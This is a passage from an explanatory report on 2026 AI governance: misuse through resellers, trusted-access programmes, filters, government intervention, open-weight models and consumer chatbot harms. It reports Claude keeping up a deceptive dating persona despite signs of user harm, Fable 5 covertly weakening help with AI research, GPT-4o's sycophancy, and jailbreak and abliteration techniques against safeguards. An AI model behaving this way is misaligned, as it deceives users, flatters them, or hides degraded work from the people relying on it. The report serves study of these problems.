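The reseller behind the chikungunya request used such an arrangement to hide what its customers were doing, according to Hindustan Times. It served dozens of life scientists, many with links to the military, in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other companies to shut the service down. The operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks Claude was helping edit papers from the same research. Anthropic has concluded that filters alone can't make its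 most capable biology models safe to offer, and that it also needs to keep some data and check who its users are.

Keeping logs reduces privacy, even for people who never chose to use the provider. When Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, the customers' private material went to Anthropic's servers. It included working login details for a database connected to a Russian defence agency and material from a Chinese police case-management system. An honest company's trade secrets could end up there the same way.

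### Products that the provider doesn't see

When a developer builds a product on an API, the provider may not know what the developer promises its customers or what they pay for.

Anthropic discovered a case of this in April 2026. A Chinese studio had used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personalities sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy credits to keep talking after using up their quota. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps seem genuine.

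The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed that users thought they were talking to a human. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted in its reasoning that the user might come to harm, for example after someone mentioned a serious illness, but it continued. Training Claude to act on such signs might have protected those users, but Anthropic needed to know how the studio advertised and charged for the apps to recognise the fraud as a whole.

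Most available controls are less reliable when the developer is dishonest. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor or restrict a model while people are using it. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but they work reliably only when the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a deploying company with the resources of a state.

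If a provider reviewed each product before launch, as OpenAI did in 2020, it could ask the developer what users believe and what they pay for. But this would take a lot of work now that anyone can sign up, and developers can lie. The dating studio, for example, built an interface that appeared only while Apple and Google were reviewing its apps.

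## Who should get the strongest models, and who decides?

A company that knows who its customers are can give different customers different models. Before 2026, most releases offered everyone the same version. In 2026, the leading developers began giving vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets, an arrangement called trusted access. It is meant to keep dangerous abilities from attackers while letting defenders use them. The companies decided for themselves who counted as a defender until June, when the US government began to intervene.

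### Narrow selection and broad verification

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison cites Anthropic's results from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

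Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which the company chose who could use the model. It first gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

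OpenAI preferred to let defenders apply for access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February, and by April the company planned to verify and admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But OpenAI initially offered its least restricted model only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

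OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw for a team that wanted to test its fix. The same model wrote the attack for a verified defender but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires the strictest vetting of users, agreed to run it. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable. The model can't verify that a user has permission to attack a site, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

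Giving the strongest models to a small group can protect many people because so much software is shared. If a few engineers repair a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits. But they can't repair software that a hospital wrote for itself or correct its network settings. The hospital or its security contractor needs access to do that. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

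Wider access also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each approved organisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use the model, through a stolen login or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and more than 99% with 5,000. Giving access to many verified organisations therefore depends on catching misuse quickly, and OpenAI requires members with the least restricted models to use phishing-resistant logins.

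The two companies' policies have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic opened a three-level verification programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved its Glasswing partners into one of the levels. Companies have also restricted access to models outside these programmes, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for biology and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had a limited release in September.

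### What defenders did with the head start

Glasswing's partners found flaws very quickly. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. Many of its maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports less often because they needed more time to write fixes. The table compares Anthropic's public tally from May, as copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with the figures Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

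| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The backlog of unfixed flaws tripled even though the share fixed doubled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports.

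The true backlog may be smaller. No outside firm checked 3,225 of the reported flaws, so some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. The tally also includes flaws found by Claude models other than Mythos Preview. However, a fix protects only people who install it, and the tally doesn't include how many have done so.

In June, security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. An early count by the security company VulnCheck supports some of his doubts. It found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers in the public catalogue of known flaws, only one explicitly from Glasswing. By November, the catalogue had 230 entries for flaws that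 Anthropic's models had found.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The industry customarily waits up to 90 days before publishing. Until then, Anthropic posts a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its details, so that people can later check that the company hasn't changed its account. Willison checked one finding himself by locating the 25 March fix for a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and he confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

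Defenders also benefited greatly from a model that anyone could buy. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code. This suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs limited open-source security more than a shortage of powerful models did, so more money for maintainers might have made the head start more valuable. The results don't show that Opus could have found the hardest flaws.

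### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its answers. When a request triggers a filter, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on.

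This is the clearest case of separating deployment from capability, because a member of the public and a security engineer may use the same trained model, but only the engineer can use all its hacking skill. In Anthropic's tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, although the testers weren't trying to evade them. More than 95% of sessions never triggered a filter, so the filters didn't affect most users.

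By November, the two versions had become even closer on some work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research, while the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%.

The separation lasts only while Anthropic controls the model, since a thief who copied the weights could run it without the filters. Capability would then matter again, as would the company's computer security.

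Anthropic also now requires businesses to let it keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including requests to Fable 5, for 30 days. Customers that rely on zero data retention may therefore have to use a weaker model, even if nobody doubts their honesty.

### Complaints from biologists and AI researchers

Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Anthropic no longer trusted its earlier, narrow biology filter, partly because the model had become good at practical science. In one test, it outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

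Anthropic's average understates how much the filters affect these users. If the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, a lawyer may never notice them, while a biologist may get the weaker model for most of the working day. An answer from Opus 4.8 is still better than a refusal, but the biologist is paying for a stronger model and may seldom get to use it.

A different restriction caused more anger because Anthropic had hidden it from users. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would weaken its help with advanced AI development without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But any AI researcher who got a poor answer could no longer tell whether the model had failed or its help had been deliberately weakened,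 which would also make independent tests of the model's abilities unreliable.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be stronger and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can cover fewer requests and cause fewer false alarms. Hiding the safeguard helps against attackers, but it also deceives honest users.

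The apology was only for keeping the restriction secret. Anthropic now openly sends requests about advanced AI development to Opus 4.8, and Willison would rather it dropped the restriction. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. Making the restriction visible doesn't address that objection. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that limits on AI research would also slow work that applies AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

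### The government steps in

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which requires officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and could choose those partners together with officials. An abandoned draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

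The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, but the government intervened in a release after ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

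Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive, together with concern about Chinese access to Mythos, alarmed the administration.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the dispute ended. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models and more information about jailbreaks. Officials let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but many of Mythos 5's other partners still had to wait. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)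 calls the result a fragile truce.

OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 at first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, the company said it was limiting the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. The Los Angeles Times, in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, puts the number at roughly 20 and describes them as approved by the administration. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI agreed because it expected this to be the quickest way to a general release, but it objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that the delay kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

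### Was the order against Anthropic justified?

The government had reason to be careful. Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models could make cyberattacks easier and more destructive, and it had a commercial interest in concluding that its filters were good enough. Three days after the release, officials couldn't rule out that a small gap in the filters would lead to a larger one. The UK's AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test, although nobody had completed one. A pause is also easier to reverse than a wave of attacks, because the company can switch its model back on.

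In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But it complains that the letter announcing the directive gave no specific reason, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

That evidence, as far as it is known, was weak. Anthropic found that weaker models could discover the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its least capable, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, Amazon's technique added almost no risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. Katie Moussouris,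 head of Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and concluded that the prompts supported defensive work.

Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a British hospital's security team. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so the order took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to repair important software.

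Stamos organised a letter of protest that nearly 150 security leaders signed. They feared that companies would strip useful abilities from their models to avoid similar punishment. Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defenders. She was partly right, because Anthropic's new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming than the old one did.

The models were off for nearly three weeks, although the known evidence concerned an ability that attackers could already get elsewhere. A pause of a few days would have been easier to defend, because officials would have had time to check whether other models could do the same things. All current models have narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to justify a recall, hardly any new model could stay on sale.

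### Companies and officials as gatekeepers

Trusted access gives power to whoever approves the users. In April, OpenAI was still deciding whether US government agencies could have GPT-5.4-Cyber, the least restricted version at the time. By late June, the government was deciding which of OpenAI's customers could have GPT-5.6. In both cases, outsiders depended on a decision they couldn't influence.

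A company may choose its partners for good security reasons and still give them a business advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller competitor without Mythos Preview would have had more trouble finding the same flaws for its customers. Letting anyone apply is fairer, but applying is easier for an established company than for an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them. Independent researchers are also the most likely to find faults that a company would prefer not to publicise.

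Officials' involvement also raises a constitutional objection. John Coleman, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free-speech group, argues that the First Amendment protects people who develop and use AI. He also complained that nobody outside the administration knew how it decided who could have the models. The National quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who supported Trump's earlier, lighter approach to AI, as warning that the action against Anthropic "significantly escalates the centralisation of control over advanced computation".

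The First Amendment restrains the government but generally not private companies, so it wouldn't help a researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away. A customer refused by one company can go to another if its model is good enough, whereas the government can close off every American provider at once. But elected officials answer to voters and courts, at least in principle, while a company answers mainly to its owners.

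Clear rules would reduce both kinds of arbitrary power. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects such as Glasswing, and wants the same legal rules for every leading developer. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help honest applicants, although overly detailed criteria would show dishonest ones what to fake. The June executive order lists better security for critical infrastructure as a reason for early access, but it includes no criteria for choosing among applicants and no legal right for rejected applicants to challenge the decision.

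## How long can restricted access keep a capability scarce?

Anthropic and the US government could decide who used Mythos only because nobody could download a comparable model. Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the people Anthropic turned away can use that instead. If they run it on their own machines, no provider can log their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Restricted access therefore delays wider access, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

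### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score on a test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model came out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

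Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Mythos Preview wouldn't qualify, so open models may be further behind the best existing model than these figures show.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla, which advocates open models, compared the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two estimates cover only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's cyber index.

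| Ability compared | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| General ability, Epoch index | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | Best open models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
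| Hacking ability, Epoch index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and the gap had narrowed by June 2026. Epoch's later figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

The answer can vary greatly with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can train a model on material resembling a public test.

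How far open models lag also depends on the user's hardware. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that runs on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below, so a criminal who relies on a home computer is further behind than one who rents a server. Price, however, can favor open models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for the open model GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

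### Working out marginal risk

A short lag doesn't prove that publishing a model does much harm, since attackers may already have had other ways to do the same thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating how much risk the open model adds. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, such as hackers using a model to find flaws in software:

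1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models. Hackers already had automated tools that search for flaws.
3. Assess the existing defences. Software companies look for flaws themselves, pay outsiders to report them and send out fixes.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk. A model that finds a flaw in a test has added little if an older tool finds it just as cheaply.
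5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. A company may be able to run the same model on its own software first.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in this example, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They reached the opposite conclusion about intimate images made without the subject's consent. Open image models made these much easier to produce, and defending against them was hard because no software update can repair the damage once an image is circulating. For several other threats, existing research was too weak to estimate the added risk.

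### Is the added risk in hacking still low?

After finding a flaw, a hacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the victim doesn't want. In July 2026, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quoted Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, as saying that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

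Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month. At first only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the weights soon became public. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model wrote complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. This difference could easily be due to chance.

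An experiment with Firefox shows how an attacker could use this skill. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before users receive them in an update, an interval known as the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the published fixes to the flaws. For about $1,000 in computing, it produced a web page that could read the files of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The method worked against six recent releases.

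GLM-5.3 also has weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and the Firefox result came from Epoch AI.

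The 2024 finding therefore no longer holds for exploits. Attackers could already reach capable closed models through stolen keys and resellers, but they faced filters and the risk of losing access. GLM-5.3 does similar work without either obstacle. The fifth step is more hopeful because developers can defend against some of this. If Mozilla shipped each fix when it published the code, the Firefox method would stop working, no matter how capable the model was.

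Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks many people exaggerated the danger. He argued in early October that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster. A wave of serious software flaws that people named "Black October" followed soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that the Firefox exploit is only one part of an attack, since the hacker still has to get victims to visit the page. This is a fair reason to expect less damage than the test results imply, though fraudsters have long been good at getting people to click on links.

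Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available. It adds that a comparison made on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

### What a developer can do before publishing

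A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the published model never learns it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after finding hacking material mixed into two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The stages were mid-training, which comes between the first broad training and the final refinement, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept general programming skills.

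Moonshot tested whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. A version of the new Kimi model trained without precautionary filtering scored 90.5%, and the published model scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

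Moonshot said it aimed not to publish a model that hacks better than any existing one. This marginal risk standard allows a very large jump in capability if a competitor's model has already made the same jump. If every developer followed it, open models would never lead in hacking, but they could keep getting better at it as the leading closed models improved.

Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But they could still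 use dangerous information if it was in the prompt or they could search for it.

The two results may differ because of what each filter had to remove. Knowledge of a particular pathogen comes from a limited set of documents. Hacking also draws on programming and logical reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep because its customers pay for them.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should also test the version an attacker would make from them, by removing the model's refusals, retraining it on dangerous material, connecting it to tools and measuring what it can do. If the altered model is too dangerous, the developer can still decide not to publish. Anthropic ran part of such a test on GLM-5.3 after its release, using abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal work. Z.ai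 could have learned this before it published the weights.

### Use the delay or try to stop the spread?

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a capability scarce permanently. The first developer to reach it spends a great deal, but others soon reach it for less. Stopping them would require increasingly intrusive control over who may own computers and train models. She recommends using the time before the capability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" in which society strengthens its defences. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking capabilities as time to prepare.

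Papadatos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry should prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities by not publishing them, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, replies that open models help defenders too. His company used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

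Open-source software has been repaired slowly since Project Glasswing began, which supports Papadatos on the speed of defence. Some organisations also need much longer than others to secure their systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank needs one month and a hospital needs nine. A six-month delay protects the bank but leaves the hospital exposed for three months. Another three months of delay would close the gap, as would enough money for the hospital to finish three months sooner.

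Delay helps less when people can do little to prepare. Another six months would not give someone shown in a faked intimate image much more protection. For this kind of harm, there is a stronger case for keeping the capability out of a published model, if the developer can remove it.

Preventing the spread would also require cooperation from China, whose companies publish the strongest open models. There are some signs of cooperation. Moonshot voluntarily filtered its training data, and in October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting tools that find flaws. The proposal was still a draft open to public comment.

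### From April to the autumn attacks

The ability to write exploits shows how quickly a restricted skill can spread.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders |
| June | Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was 4 to 7 months behind closed models in AISI's hacking tests |
| August | Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for Chrome |
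| From September | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| 1–16 October | Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access |

GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview, sooner than the shortest delay Anthropic had expected. Attacks then rose within weeks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the Japanese regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month in the spring. The daily rate has since risen at least sevenfold, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

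The timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 or any other open model caused the rise. The NCSC does say that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* adds that Russian hackers have been retraining open models for intelligence work. Neither article reports how many of the attacks depended on open models, or which ones.

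The attacks also didn't use the skill that Anthropic withheld. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes automated tools that look for internet-connected systems and try lists of weak passwords. The attackers didn't exploit newly discovered flaws, or even old ones that already had a fix. A model much weaker than GLM-5.3 could do this work.

The same article offers another explanation. Artex and Cairn, two free programs that test a network's security by attacking it automatically, also came out this year, and criminals can use them as easily as defenders can. They might have increased attacks even if open models had stopped improving in the spring.

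The available counts can't separate these causes. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, but it hasn't published a comparable number for the autumn. The Japanese figures count reports, and one breach at a shared supplier could lead to many reports. Investigators would need to know which model each attacker used, but an attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no records with its developer.

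## Which harms come from the design of consumer chatbots?

Restricting access to the strongest models doesn't protect people whom an ordinary chatbot is already harming. Since 2025, users, parents and regulators have accused chatbots of encouraging delusions, drawing teenagers into damaging relationships and editing photographs of strangers to make them appear undressed. A chatbot can do any of this without being the most capable model of its time. These harms depend more on how the company makes the chatbot behave, who it allows to use it and what it lets them do with the results. The company makes some of these choices during post-training, when it gives the model a personality, and others when it builds the app.

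### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's manner partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score its replies. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. OpenAI believes that each change looked good by itself, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had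 been limiting flattery.

In a simplified example with invented scores, an honest reply gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the reward and approval 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Training then makes the model more flattering, although nobody at the company wanted that.

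Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding and conversation, checked how it responded to malicious users, and tried it with a small number of ordinary users. The test results were good, and the users liked the update. But the user trial measured much the same kind of approval that had helped make the model sycophantic, so flattery could raise the score. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

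The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

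This episode is unusually good evidence about design because OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the same model. The two versions differed in post-training, and OpenAI already offered a more capable model, o3. Central control also mattered, because OpenAI could replace the model for every ChatGPT user within about a day. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the flattering version had harmed.

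### Character.AI and its young users

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters and keep people company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiffs alleged that a 14-year-old formed an intense emotional relationship with one of these chatbots and died by suicide. They blamed the product's design and the way it interacted with him, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). Their complaint didn't depend on the model having any advanced ability.

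Character.AI denied liability, arguing that the chatbot's words are protected speech and that product liability doesn't cover a service or the ideas it conveys, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed the claims about defective design and missing warnings to proceed. K&L Gates says the court treated the app as a product at that stage, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the app is a product.

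The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled five cases in 2026. The company has also barred users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026). The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so lawsuits may not have been the main cause. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* identifies the winning bidder as Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Disney would separately pay $20 million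 for a technology licence. A Delaware court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

A coalition of US states has objected to the bankruptcy sale of Character.AI because the buyer would also get adult users' chat histories. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that, according to the states, these include conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The states also say the contract would not oblige the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. Character.AI replies that it is selling a working platform, not a database, and that the sale excludes data from users under 18. Relying on a company's own rules to protect people has a weakness, since a new owner may be free to change them.

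### *Raine v. OpenAI*

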